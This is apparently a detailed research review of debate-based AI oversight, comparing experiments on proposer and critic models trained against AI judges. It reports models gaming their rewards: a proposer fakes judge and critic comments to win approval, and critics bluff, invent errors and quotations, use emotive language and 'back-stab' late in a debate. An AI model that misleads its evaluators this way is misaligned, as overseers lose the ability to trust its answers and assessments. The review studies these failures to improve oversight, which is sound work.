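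Khan and colleagues tested quotation more directly. AI judges were most accurate when they read only quotations, less accurate when they read quotations with arguments, and least accurate when they read only arguments. The arguments helped the debater defending the wrong answer. Human judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates. In 67% of those errors, the debater defending the right answer had chosen its quotations poorly. Failure to answer the opponent contributed to 26% of the errors.

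Replies also seem to have mattered little in the trained debates. Judges were as accurate after one turn as after two, and Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that refutation affected verdicts. The training therefore seems to have improved the debaters' advocacy more than their criticism. That makes the result hard to apply to programming, where the judge already has the whole program, so a critic gains nothing by quoting it and has to construct a counterexample instead.

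One result does suggest that an opponent adds more than extra text. Before its DPO training, the debater model picked the right answer to 66% of the questions when free to choose. On those questions, judge accuracy was almost the same with debate (82.5%) as with double consultancy (82.2%). On the questions the model got wrong, where a proposer free to choose its answer would most need a critic, judge accuracy was 65.7% with debate and 62.0% with double consultancy.

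### The four pairings

To isolate the effect of training one side, an experimenter would run all four combinations of trained and untrained debaters and record judge accuracy in each. In a proposer–critic game, the critic attacks whatever answer the proposer gives, so it argues for the truth only when the proposer is wrong. The experimenter therefore also has to track which side has the right answer in each combination.

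The table gives two invented sets of results, both with the 4-point gain from training both sides.

| Side with the right answer | Side with the wrong answer | Judge accuracy, case A | Judge accuracy, case B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Untrained | Untrained | 75% | 75% |
| Trained | Untrained | 86% | 90% |
| Untrained | Trained | 64% | 68% |
| Trained | Trained | 79% | 79% |

If half of the proposer's answers are right, a trained critic facing an untrained proposer argues for the truth half of the time, so judge accuracy is the average of the two middle rows. In case A this average is 75%, and training the critic alone does not improve accuracy. Once the proposer is trained, training the critic as well raises accuracy from 75% to 79%. In case B, training the critic alone raises accuracy by the full amount, to 79%, but training the critic does not help if the proposer has already been trained.

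Case A looks like a threshold and case B like an immediate benefit, but neither self-play results nor the average win rate can distinguish them. Both cases show a 4-point gain in self-play, and in both the trained model beats the untrained one 61% of the time on average, since (86 + 36)/2 and (90 + 32)/2 are both 61.

The effect of training the critic alone also depends on how often the proposer is right, because a critic that must always object attacks right answers more often as the proposer improves. The Llama debater is right 66% of the time. At that rate, training the critic alone would lower judge accuracy to 71.5% in case A and raise it to only 75.5% in case B. These estimates ignore the fact that questions the proposer gets wrong tend to be harder to judge.

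### What the published win rates can fill in

Arnesen and colleagues did run the mixed pairings. Every saved version of the model debated every other on both sides of each question, and the fully trained model beat the version that had only imitated transcripts 82.5% of the time. But they counted a win whenever the judge's confidence in a debater, averaged over the two sides, exceeded 50%. Let *c*₊ be the judge's confidence in the right answer when only its defender is trained, and *c*₋ the same confidence when only the opponent is trained. The trained model wins if

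$$\frac{c_+ + (1-c_-)}{2}>\frac12,\quad\text{that is, if } c_+>c_-.$$

The 82.5% therefore shows that the right answer usually did better with the trained model defending it than attacking it. It does not give the judge's accuracy in either pairing, but the researchers could calculate both accuracies from their existing debates without further training.

The tournament of Khan and colleagues allows a little more, because their win rates are plain averages of verdicts over the two sides. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 selection beat its unoptimized self 77.4% of the time. If *A*₊ and *A*₋ are judge accuracy when only the right or only the wrong side is optimized, then

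$$A_+-A_-=2\times 77.4\%-100\%=54.8\text{ points}.$$

For Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 selection, the win rate was 59.9% and the difference was 19.8 points. Which side receives the optimization clearly matters a lot. But the two middle rows differed by 22 points in both invented cases. To tell those cases apart, we need the average of the two rows, and averaging the win rate over sides removes it.

Khan and colleagues also gave each debater separate ratings for defending right and wrong answers, which could be used to predict results for all four pairings. But under the Elo formula, a better debater shifts the log-odds of winning by the same amount against any opponent. This largely determines in advance whether a better critic matters more once the proposer has improved, so the ratings can't be used to test it. Radhakrishnan plotted judge accuracy against the difference in rating between the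 honest and dishonest debaters and found a substantial effect, but also reported no separate figures for the four pairings.

Even complete figures from pairing a trained model with an older version of itself would show only how those two models perform against each other. The trained model learned against an opponent that kept improving, and a critic trained throughout against a fixed proposer might have learned to behave differently.

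### Judge accuracy without over-optimized answers

In all three experiments, the researchers assigned the answers, so no debater could over-optimize them by searching for a wrong answer that the judge would find attractive. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024), one of the researchers behind the self-play study, acknowledges that these methods had made the supervisor more accurate, but that nobody had yet used them to train a model to give more accurate answers.

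The 4-point gain still counts against the strictest version of the threshold claim, that training the critic cannot help until the proposer over-optimizes. If training the defender of a wrong answer never makes the judge more accurate, then training only the opponent must raise accuracy by at least the 4 points gained from training both. A trained critic would then help on wrong answers even with an unoptimized proposer.

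However, the comparison was with a small model that had learned from transcripts, and a capable prompted critic might already quote the story as well as the trained one did. The argument also doesn't cover cases where the answer is right. In those cases, the same training would have made the critic better at defending a falsehood.

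## Reinforcement learning with a critic that learns alongside the proposer

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported experiments in which the proposer chose its own answers, unlike in the reading-comprehension studies, and learned from the judge's verdicts over a long training run. Training a critic alongside the proposer raised its peak accuracy by about 2 percentage points and prevented the collapse that followed when there was no critic. They found no benefit from critics that did not learn. That comparison is the most direct evidence so far on whether the critic needs training, but they describe it in a single sentence.

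### What happens in a training step

One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both proposer and critic. The judge is the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which votes eight times on each answer and stays fixed throughout training. The problems come from competition mathematics, so the researchers can check final answers automatically. The proposer and critic reason privately before they write, and none of the models can run code or search the web. The researchers limit the critic to 50, 100 or 150 visible words, depending on the run, so that it can't win by writing more.

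The proposer's prompt includes a warning that an opponent will look for any error. The judge's instructions are to rule only on the original final answer, to ignore persuasive language, and to reject any solution that relies on an advanced theorem without proving it, since the proposer might invent one. The judge gets nearly the same instructions in the baseline without a critic.

Each training example trains only one turn, which the program picks at random. If it picks the answer, the model writes several answers to the same problem, each answer gets one critique, and the judge's votes determine the answers' rewards. If it picks the critique, the model writes one answer and several critiques of it, and only the critiques receive rewards. About half of the training examples therefore train the proposer. Debates with a rebuttal have three turns, so about a third of the examples train the opening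 answer.

### The main result

| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy | Later in training |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% | Reward rises while judge MCC and accuracy fall |
| Judge, co-trained critic | 4 | 74.7% | MCC is stable for much longer and accuracy holds |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

Training on the true answers beat the baseline by 4.7 points, and debate beat it by 2.1, so debate recovered

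$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6}=\frac{2.1}{4.7}\approx 45\%$$

of the gap. This percentage is sensitive to small errors because both differences are small. If debate's true peak were half a point lower, it would have recovered 34% of the gap, and if it were half a point higher, 55%.

Comparing peaks makes the baseline look better than it would in practice, because the researchers used the true answers to find each run's best point. A developer working on tasks without known answers could not tell when to stop, and would probably train past the peak because the reward would still be rising. For such a developer, debate's main advantage is that accuracy does not collapse after the peak.

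Kenton and colleagues also tried to reduce hacking without a critic. In one experiment, the judge compared two solutions and rewarded the better one, but the proposer learned to exploit this even faster. In another, the proposer had to write its solution in short numbered steps. Its accuracy peaked lower than the baseline's and fell faster. So not just any change to the baseline would have helped.

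### What the proposer learned

Without a critic, the proposer learned to write comments in the voices of the judge and the absent critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers included such comments, and by 60% of the way through, almost all of them did.

In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile at different times of day, and the secretary always types the top one. At lunch, a colleague learns that the secretary has already typed letter 8. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters? The proposer worked out that any of the 128 subsets of letters 1 to 7 could still be on the pile. It then assumed that letter 9 would arrive next and answered 128.

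But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive after some of the others are done. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there is one possible order without letter 9 and *k* + 1 places where it could appear. The correct count is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2)=704.$$

The proposer never examined its assumption and added comments from an imagined critic who found no flaws and an imagined judge who praised the logic, including the line "Very easy to follow. Correct. Easy win." The real judge repeated the argument and accepted it. Over the baseline runs, the judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge's weights were frozen, so the change must have come from the text it was reading.

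With a co-trained critic, the proposer did not develop the same hacking behaviour, though it still took shortcuts. In one problem, two sums of ratios add up to 8 and the task is to find their smallest possible product. Calling the first sum *E*, the three ratios in it are the roots of

$$t^3-Et^2+(8-E)t-1=0.$$

The proposer checked only that the derivative of this cubic had real roots, which gave *E* ≥ 3.62 and a product of about 15.86. The critic objected that the cubic has only one real root at this value of *E*, so no three real ratios could give that value. The judge confirmed this with its own calculation and rejected the answer. The true minimum is 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97, so the proposer's answer was too low by less than 1%.

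That critique is good evidence that a critic can help, but an untrained critic might have made the same point. Kenton and colleagues found that the trained critic mainly did two things. It pointed out steps the proposer had skipped, which often convinced the judge, and it quibbled over the wording of problems, which occasionally won some votes but rarely a majority.

Another experiment suggests why hacking takes over so easily. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, accuracy on new problems fell most under true-answer rewards. The ability to win over the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, the proposer could learn a trick from the few problems where hacking works and use it on almost any other.

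### How reliable is a difference of 2.1 points?

The four debate runs used different settings. Three had different word limits and one had a different critic prompt, and Kenton and colleagues combined them before calculating the peak. They checked that the runs behaved similarly, reached similar peaks, and varied about as much as the baseline's random seeds. Combining the runs therefore probably didn't create the difference, although each debate setting was run only once.

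A more serious problem is that they treated repeated answers to the same question as independent. Hard questions tend to produce several wrong answers and easy ones several right answers, so ten answers to one question tell us less than one answer to each of ten questions. With *m* answers per question and a correlation of *ρ* between them, the variance of the estimated accuracy increases by a factor of

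$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

As an example with invented figures, suppose each condition had 500 questions with eight answers each. If all 4,000 answers were independent, the standard error of the difference between debate and the baseline would be about 1 point. With a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same question, it would be about 2.1 points, as large as the difference itself. Comparing the two conditions question by question would recover some of the lost precision. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring this correlation makes their estimated probability that debate has the highest peak too confident, but they do not correct for it.

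The way they chose the peaks may also favour debate slightly. They picked each run's best point and measured its accuracy on the same validation answers, so a lucky batch could raise the result. This is more likely for a curve that stays near its maximum for a long time than for one that rises and quickly falls. The baseline's later collapse is too large to be explained by how they measured the peaks.

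### When each player stops improving

In self-play, a steady win rate doesn't show that learning has stopped, because both players may be improving at the same pace. Kenton and colleagues checked for this with cross-play, pairing each saved version of one player with versions of the other from 5% of the training run earlier and later. The following invented win rates for the proposer show how this works.

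| | Proposer at 20% of training | Proposer at 25% | Proposer at 30% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Critic at 20%** | 60% | 66% | — |
| **Critic at 25%** | 54% | 60% | 66% |
| **Critic at 30%** | — | 54% | 60% |

Later versions of the proposer and the critic each do better against a fixed opponent. This improvement doesn't show in the win rate between versions from the same point in training, which stays at 60%.

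In the actual runs, the critic kept improving in this sense for roughly the first 25% of training, and the proposer for about the first 40%. Validation accuracy also levelled off about 40% of the way through training. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycles of players repeatedly adopting and abandoning the same strategies.

If the critic had little left to learn after 25% of the run, a copy frozen at that point might have worked for the rest of training. But the proposer would then have had a fixed opponent to exploit. The cross-play test can't settle this because it compares only versions that are close together in training. It doesn't test whether late players had forgotten how to beat much older opponents, or how the untrained critic would have fared against the fully trained proposer. A higher win rate may also come from misleading the judge.

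### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words. The judge could rarely solve the problems itself, so it relied more on the debaters. Judge MCC held up best when the proposer could rebut the critique, less well with a critique alone, and worst without a critic. Proposer accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, training under the weakened judge came close to the accuracy reached under the standard judge with a critique alone.

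In one of these debates, the proposer had to find *x* + *y* given that *y* = ¾*x* and *x*ʸ = *y*ˣ, and correctly found 448/81. The critic urged the judge to look closely at the derivative of (ln *t*)/*t*, which the proposer had worked out correctly, but named no error. The proposer explained the derivative in its rebuttal, and the judge accepted the answer. We can't tell whether the judge would have rejected it without that explanation.

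Preliminary runs with the standard judge showed no benefit from a rebuttal. Kenton and colleagues think this is because the judge was already staying accurate with a critique alone. Elasky and colleagues had also seen little benefit from rebuttals with fully trained models.

The rebuttal may help partly by slowing learning, since it reduces the opening answer's share of the training examples from a half to a third. Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that longer debates can slow learning. They trained the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B to answer multiple-choice questions wrongly, then trained it further through self-play debate. On ordinary topics the proposer recovered most of its accuracy, but somewhat more slowly when the debates had more rounds. The slowdown was greater on health questions, where a prompt told the debaters to underperform. They favour a different explanation for this larger slowdown,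 that the instruction stopped learning on other topics from carrying over to health.

Weakening the judge also both lowers its accuracy and widens the gap in ability between it and the proposer. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate these two effects by training two small Qwen models on school mathematics without a critic, using judges of various sizes. Before training, Wang measured each judge's AUC, the chance that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one.

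Across 12 pairings of judge and proposer, judges with a higher AUC ended up less deeply fooled (rank correlation −0.69). The gap in ability was a weaker predictor (−0.30), though 12 pairings are too few to establish that AUC predicts better. Against the smaller proposer, a judge with 1.5 billion parameters went from accepting 45% of wrong answers to 99%, while a judge with 7 billion parameters from the same family went from 16% to 47%.

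All but one of Wang's judges were at least as large as the proposer, so the results may not apply to a clearly weaker judge. They do suggest that a critic can make the judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones, even if the judge remains far less capable than the proposer.

### The critics that did not learn

The main comparison has no run with an untrained critic, so the only evidence on the value of training the critic comes from preliminary runs. Kenton and colleagues write that debates with frozen critics, and debates that allowed draws, performed about as well as the baseline or worse. They conclude that training the critic together with the proposer is essential.

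They give no accuracy figures or learning curves for these runs, and do not say how many there were. They also do not name the frozen critic or give its prompt. They describe it as an API critic, meaning the training program called it as an outside service, so it may not have been the same model as the proposer. Their blog post does not mention the experiment. The runs with draws tested a different scoring rule, so those runs do not show whether the critic has to learn.

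The finding fits the theory that a frozen critic leaves the proposer with a fixed reward to exploit. Kenton and colleagues suggest in their blog post that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed reward unless something in the training process prevents it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly describes how a model in training can start giving kinds of answers that a fixed evaluator doesn't judge well. It recommends updating the evaluator too, but warns that both sides may settle into a less visible form of hacking.

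However, this explains why a frozen critic would eventually fail, but not why it would never help. A useful critic should have delayed the hacking or raised the peak before the proposer learned to exploit it, as the prompted critics did when Arcadia Alignment selected answers by sampling. A learning curve would show whether that happened.

Training the critic may have achieved something that a better prompt could have achieved without it. The default prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. By the end it rarely did, because conceding earned no reward. A frozen critic with the same prompt would have gone on conceding. One of the four debate runs used a prompt that told the critic not to endorse the solution, and training led to the same behaviour as with the default prompt. But this shows only that the wording matters little once the critic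 is trained.

Freezing the critic also means the model gets no practice at finding errors. When the proposer and critic share weights, that practice may improve the model's own answers, so co-training could be essential even if trained critiques helped the judge no more than untrained ones.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that the proposer's gains do not depend closely on the quality of the critiques. Using the weakened judge, the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers and the critic to mislead the judge. The proposer soon learned during training to ignore its instruction, but the critic kept inventing flaws, which reduced judge MCC. The proposer's peak accuracy was still roughly the same as in ordinary debate with that judge.

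### Was the proposer under less pressure?

The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. If the size of each update were proportional to both, each step would change the proposer's answers only about an eighth as much as a baseline step. This probably overestimates the slowdown, because many training algorithms rescale their updates, which would offset some of the reduction, and because training the critic also changes the weights it shares with the proposer.

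Even a fourfold slowdown in the proposer's learning could make the critic appear to have prevented hacking that the proposer had not had time to learn. The baseline proposer was impersonating the judge or critic in about 90% of its answers after 30% of the run. At a quarter of the speed, it would need 120% of the run to reach that point, so training would end first.

A baseline run with the lower learning rate would have tested this, but the three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds. Kenton and colleagues note that debate needs more steps to reach its peak and count this as one of its drawbacks, though a proposer that learns more slowly would produce the same delay.

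Lower optimization pressure can reduce reward hacking without a critic. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model on school mathematics with a small Qwen judge that could see the true answers. The model still learned to fool the judge with surplus brackets and HTML tags, and accuracy peaked early while the judge's scores kept rising. A penalty on KL divergence and a penalty on large gradients each prevented most of this, and the gradient penalty gave better final accuracy. The KL penalty that Liu and colleagues tried did not prevent hacking, so this approach does not always work.

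Two of Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that pressure is not the whole explanation. First, debate reached a higher peak than the baseline, whereas a pure slowdown would reach the same peak later. However, a lower learning rate can also raise the peak, and the difference was only 2.1 points. Second, with a critique but no rebuttal, judge MCC held up much less well under the weakened judge than under the standard one. If the learning rate was the same in both cases, slow training alone was not enough to keep the judge reliable.

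Besides counting steps, Wang measured how far some of the proposers had moved from the starting model, in KL divergence, when the judge began to fail. In one comparison, the more easily fooled judge began to fail after the proposer had moved 5 to 7 nats, and the more robust one after about 14 to 16. Training with true answers under the same recipe improved the larger proposer's accuracy by 5.4 points, while training with a judge produced no clear gain for any judge. For debate, plotting judge MCC and proposer accuracy against KL divergence would show whether the critic helped at the same distance from the starting model or only slowed the proposer down.

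The same uncertainty affects the comparison with frozen critics.

| | No critic | Frozen critic | Co-trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model practises criticism | No | No | Yes |
| Share of examples that train the answer | All | Not reported | About half |
| Learning rate | Baseline | Not reported | A quarter of the baseline |
| Result | 72.6% peak accuracy | Similar to no critic, or worse | 74.7% peak accuracy |

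A frozen critic needs no training examples, so the whole batch would naturally have gone to training the proposer. If Kenton and colleagues did that, they trained the proposer harder against the frozen critic than against the trained one, and harder still if they also kept the baseline's learning rate. The frozen critic may then have failed because the proposer was learning several times faster. Without knowing the batch split and learning rate, we have reason to suspect from this experiment that the critic must learn, but not enough to establish it.

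## How a trained critic learns to mislead the judge

Training the critic can also make the judge less reliable. A critic rewarded with 1 − *r* gets the same reward for swaying the judge with a false objection as with a true one. When the proposer's answer is right, the critic can win only by misleading the judge. As the proposer improves, such cases make up more of the critic's training.

Let *a* be proposer accuracy, and let ρ be the share of answers that the judge rejects after reading the critique, counted separately for right and wrong answers. The critic's average reward is

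$$a\,\rho_{\text{right}}+(1-a)\,\rho_{\text{wrong}}.$$

A developer wants the judge to reject only wrong answers, but the critic's reward rises with rejections whether the answer is right or wrong. Suppose the critic could learn either to find better counterexamples, which would raise the share of wrong answers rejected from 80% to 95%, or to bluff, which would raise the share of right answers rejected from 10% to 30%. With these invented figures, the critic's average reward would increase as follows.

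| Proposer accuracy | Gain from better counterexamples | Gain from bluffing |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 0.105 | 0.060 |
| 50% | 0.075 | 0.100 |
| 70% | 0.045 | 0.140 |
| 90% | 0.015 | 0.180 |

When the proposer is weak, the critic gets more reward for finding real faults than for claiming false ones, but when the proposer is right 90% of the time, it gets twelve times as much reward for claiming false faults as for finding real ones.

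A single training step shows how a critic can learn to invent errors. Suppose the model writes four critiques of one right answer, and the judge votes eight times after each. In two critiques the model concedes and wins no votes, in one it raises a vague doubt and wins one vote, and in one it confidently invents an error and wins three. The rewards are 0, 0, 1/8 and 3/8, with a mean of 1/8. Training makes the invented error more likely because it scored above the mean, and the concessions less likely because they scored below it. The update is based on the judge's votes, not on whether the answer was right.

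### A better proposer and a worse judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent experiments by Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau (2026), in which the critic learned to mislead the judge. Both debaters were Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, and the judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The questions came from the two hardest of the five levels of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. In the two-turn version, the proposer gave a solution and the critic replied. The four-turn version added a rebuttal from the proposer and a final response from the critic.

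Wells and colleagues compared these debates with two runs that had no critic. One, which they call consultancy, used the judge's verdict as the reward, and the other used the true answers. With the Llama judge, proposer accuracy rose in every run, and both debate runs finished above consultancy and below true-answer training.

The judge's verdicts got worse, however. In the four-turn run, judge accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more right answers. The transcripts show that this happened because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, repeatedly calling the solution incomplete or short of a proof. In the four-turn game, the critic also learned to agree with the proposer at first and then attack in its final response, when the proposer could no longer reply. Wells and colleagues call this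 a "back-stab" strategy.

Proposer accuracy could still rise, because the proposer learns from how its attempts rank against one another, and the judge could be less likely to reject a right answer than a wrong one. The researchers suggest this may be acceptable to a developer who cares only about the proposals, but they think the judge hacking may be their most important observation. They blame it on the rules of the game, which give the critic no reason to be honest and let it speak last.

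The researchers repeated the experiment with a stronger judge, the same Qwen model that played the debaters. This judge could classify the answers almost perfectly at the start, and the four kinds of training produced similar proposer accuracy. Like the weaker judge, it began to reject more right answers in the four-turn run, but the increase was slower and smaller.

These are early results from a single random seed. Wells and colleagues put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts, and they did not test the effect of a note about seeking the truth in the debaters' prompts. Kenton and colleagues note that the Qwen model had little room to improve on the task even before training, both as solver and as judge. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. Easy questions also favour a bluffing critic, since most of the answers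 it sees are right.

Wells and colleagues did not run debate with a static critic, though they say they particularly want to. This is the most serious gap in their evidence on the value of training the critic, because debate's advantage over consultancy could have come from having any critic at all. The change they traced to the critic's training was that spurious critiques increased. They also mention then-forthcoming work at Arcadia Alignment suggesting that a static critic might outperform a trained one in similar settings.

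### Longer critiques, bluffs and ignored instructions

Kenton and colleagues kept the judge reliable for much longer, but only after restricting the critic. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem. The researchers attribute this to the judge's preference for longer text. They think judge hacking is "probably the default result" of debate training unless developers constrain the players.

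Word limits, enforced by deducting reward in proportion to any excess, stopped the critic from dominating. At the loosest limit, 150 words, the critic still became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic phrasing. It occasionally dominated again, but proposer accuracy stayed stable.

The limit can prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error clearly enough for the judge to follow. It may also favour the wrong kind of objection, because explaining why a step deep in a proof fails can take several sentences, while claiming that the proposer misread the question takes one.

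The critic made claims of that kind in the runs with the weakened judge. It invented quotations from the proposer's solution or falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, often in bold or capital letters. Its valid objections were nearly always about copying mistakes. When given a chance to reply, the proposer also used capitals and accusations. But the judge focused more on the mathematics than it had without the reply, so the extra turn still seems to have helped.

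Better instructions did not solve the problem, since training overrode the prompt telling the critic to confirm correct solutions. In runs where the prompts told the players to mislead the judge, the proposer at first sometimes wrote that it was supposed to be wrong. Without a critic, the proposer took about a fifth of training to learn to ignore the instruction.

The misleading critic was prompted to attack right answers and defend wrong ones. Early in training, it often missed obvious errors or conceded to plainly flawed mathematics. The proposer could win more easily by solving the problem, so training led it to ignore its dishonest prompt and stop giving wrong answers on purpose. But the critic was rewarded for attacking right answers, so it kept inventing flaws under its dishonest prompt, and training made it dishonest under its honest prompt too.

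### A critic that knows the answer but can't convince the judge

If the critic's reward causes the problem, one possible fix is to calculate that reward from the true answers instead. Kenton and colleagues tried this in a diagnostic experiment, training only the critic and keeping the proposer fixed.

In one version, the critic replaced the judge and earned reward for correctly classifying each solution as right or wrong. It learned to do this reasonably well on new problems. In the other version, the frozen judge still gave the verdict and the critic earned reward when that verdict was correct, so it had to defend right answers as well as expose wrong ones. Its reward increased only slowly.

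The model could evidently learn to tell right answers from wrong ones, so the judge may be the bottleneck. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may be too noisy to show the critic which explanations work, or that the judge may stick too firmly to its first assessment. They tested neither explanation. Classifying a solution is also simpler than explaining the verdict to someone else, and the researchers caution that the two rewards are not directly comparable, so a slow learning curve alone doesn't prove that the judge was the cause.

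The judging rules may have made persuasion harder. The judge has to rule on the final answer, and a solution with a faulty step can still reach the right number. So even after the critic exposes a fault, the judge may have to solve the problem itself to find out whether the answer is wrong. On its own, this judge solved only 67% of the validation problems.

In the ordinary game, a critic facing such a judge can still raise its reward by exploiting the judge's blind spots. Kenton and colleagues think this is much easier to learn than convincing the judge of the truth.

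### How easily judges give up a right verdict

AI judges' errors may also favour the critic. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files to check whether an AI agent had completed a task. The researchers added one false sentence to the judge's instructions, saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached a verdict. The expert's supposed verdict was the opposite of the one the judge had reached without that sentence.

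Across four judges and five sets of tasks, this overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that the judges had originally got right. On four of the five sets, it was easier to make a judge reject good work with a false report of failure than to make it accept bad work with a false report of success.

In a related test, telling the judge that a fault existed affected it far more than asking it to check for one, and "definitely" had more effect than "might". A critic trained to win could easily learn to assert faults and to sound certain. In 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude models, the judge checked the work and stated the right conclusion, then deferred to the expert anyway.

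A critic will probably have less influence than this supposed expert. The note had only about half as much effect when it appeared partway through the record of the agent's work, and a debate judge usually knows that the critic is a contestant. But a critic can invent a calculation to support its claim, while the note contained no evidence.

People can also be swayed by tactics that have nothing to do with the truth. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge debates about four detective stories. In each debate, two models accused different suspects. In most debates, the researchers had one side use a tactic aimed at a known bias: anchoring the judge to facts stated early, making fallacious arguments, using professional-sounding jargon or writing more. Sometimes this side accused the real culprit and sometimes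 an innocent suspect.

The judges chose the side using the tactic in 174 of 297 cases, or 59%. Those who failed to identify that side as the biased one chose it 63% of the time, while the 30% of judges who did identify it chose it 48% of the time. Liu and colleagues estimate that the tactics shifted choices by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. No single tactic had a statistically significant effect.

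The raw figures suggest that using a tactic helped the second speaker more than the first. The first speaker was chosen by 71% of judges when neither speaker used a tactic, 67% when only the first speaker used one, and 50% when only the second did. The critic usually speaks second in a proposer–critic game, so critics may gain more from these tactics than proposers do, although only 72 people judged the debates without tactics.

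The debaters in this study followed scripts rather than learning the tactics through training. The researchers also kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the other. More importantly, the human judges were right only about half the time, with or without the tactics. The study shows that style can move an uncertain judge, but it does not measure how much accuracy a competent judge would lose.

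### When training teaches the debaters almost nothing

A different reward might favor honesty in theory and still fail in practice. Guan and Hou (*When Debate Fails*, 2026) trained models to play prover–estimator debate, a newer game meant to stop a debater from hiding a flaw in a step that is too hard to check. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks the smaller claim whose probability it thinks is most wrong, and the process repeats on that claim until a stronger model checks the last one.

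Guan and Hou used reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY and started with two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained one copy, the estimator, to give accurate probabilities and the other, the prover, to find the estimator's mistakes. They write in their abstract that the agents converged on strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed no information.

Their measurements support only the second description. The prover's KL divergence from its starting model stayed almost flat, and its average reward was mostly negative. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. In a sample debate from a 3-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims were barely related to the original one, and the estimator gave each a probability near 50%. An 8-billion-parameter model showed no clear learning either.

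Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and they argue that scale alone does not explain it. But they also list small models, shallow debates and noisy rewards among their limitations. In the main experiment, they updated the prover only once every five iterations for at most 100 iterations, and about 20 updates are too few to show that the incentives are unlearnable. The paper is evidence that debaters can fail to learn a complicated game, whereas Wells and colleagues' critic learned a simple game well enough to mislead the judge.

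### Changing the rules of the debate

Wells and colleagues propose two changes to the rules but do not know whether such changes would make debate robust or only lead to subtler failures. Word limits are the only restriction on the critic supported by direct evidence from training, and they have to be tight. Wells and colleagues' cap of 768 tokens still left the critic plenty of room for emotive attacks. Kenton and colleagues' much shorter limits controlled the critic's dominance but did not stop it from bluffing when the judge was weak.

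One proposed change is to penalise the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. Wells and colleagues have not tested it. A proposer rewarded for winning would call every critique spurious, so someone would have to decide whether it had shown this. If the same judge decides, the penalty depends on the judgement that the critic has learned to exploit.

Suppose a false objection wins with probability *w* and draws a penalty *P* with probability *d*, while a true objection wins with probability *v* and wrongly draws the penalty with probability *e*. If conceding earns nothing, bluffing stops paying and true objections remain worthwhile only when

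$$\frac{w}{d}<P<\frac{v}{e}.$$

With invented values of *w* = 0.4, *d* = 0.5, *v* = 0.8 and *e* = 0.2, any penalty between 0.8 and 4 works. If training makes the bluffs more convincing, so that *w* = 0.7 and *d* = 0.1, the penalty would have to exceed 7, and a penalty that large would also deter true objections. The penalty works only while the judge can recognize most bluffs.

The other proposal is to have both debaters write their final statements at the same time, so that the critic no longer has the last word. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the debaters spoke simultaneously in each turn, and judge accuracy rose with training. But that study did not test alternating speeches, so it does not show that speaking simultaneously helped. A critic could still save a new false claim for its final statement, when the proposer could no longer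 answer it. Banning new claims in final statements would address this if the judge could enforce the ban.

Human judges may favour the first speaker instead. In Liu and colleagues' study, judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story had a fixed speaking order, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories, and the difference may have little to do with order.

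### Stronger judges and juries

A stronger judge seems to delay hacking and may reduce it, but doesn't rule it out. Wells and colleagues' critic took longer to mislead the Qwen judge than the Llama judge, and Kenton and colleagues' judge was more reliable when it could reason privately. But Brown and colleagues found no consistent advantage for more capable judges. In their experiment, the Claude judges changed correct verdicts more often when they had investigated for longer.

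Telling the judge to be sceptical can protect its right verdicts, but it can also make the judge less likely to correct its wrong ones. When Brown and colleagues warned Claude Sonnet 4.6 that earlier reviews might be unreliable and told it to reach its own conclusion, the false note overturned 5% of its right verdicts instead of 18%. The share of its wrong verdicts that the note corrected also fell, from 30% to 12%. A debate judge given the same instruction might resist false objections but miss more of the true ones.

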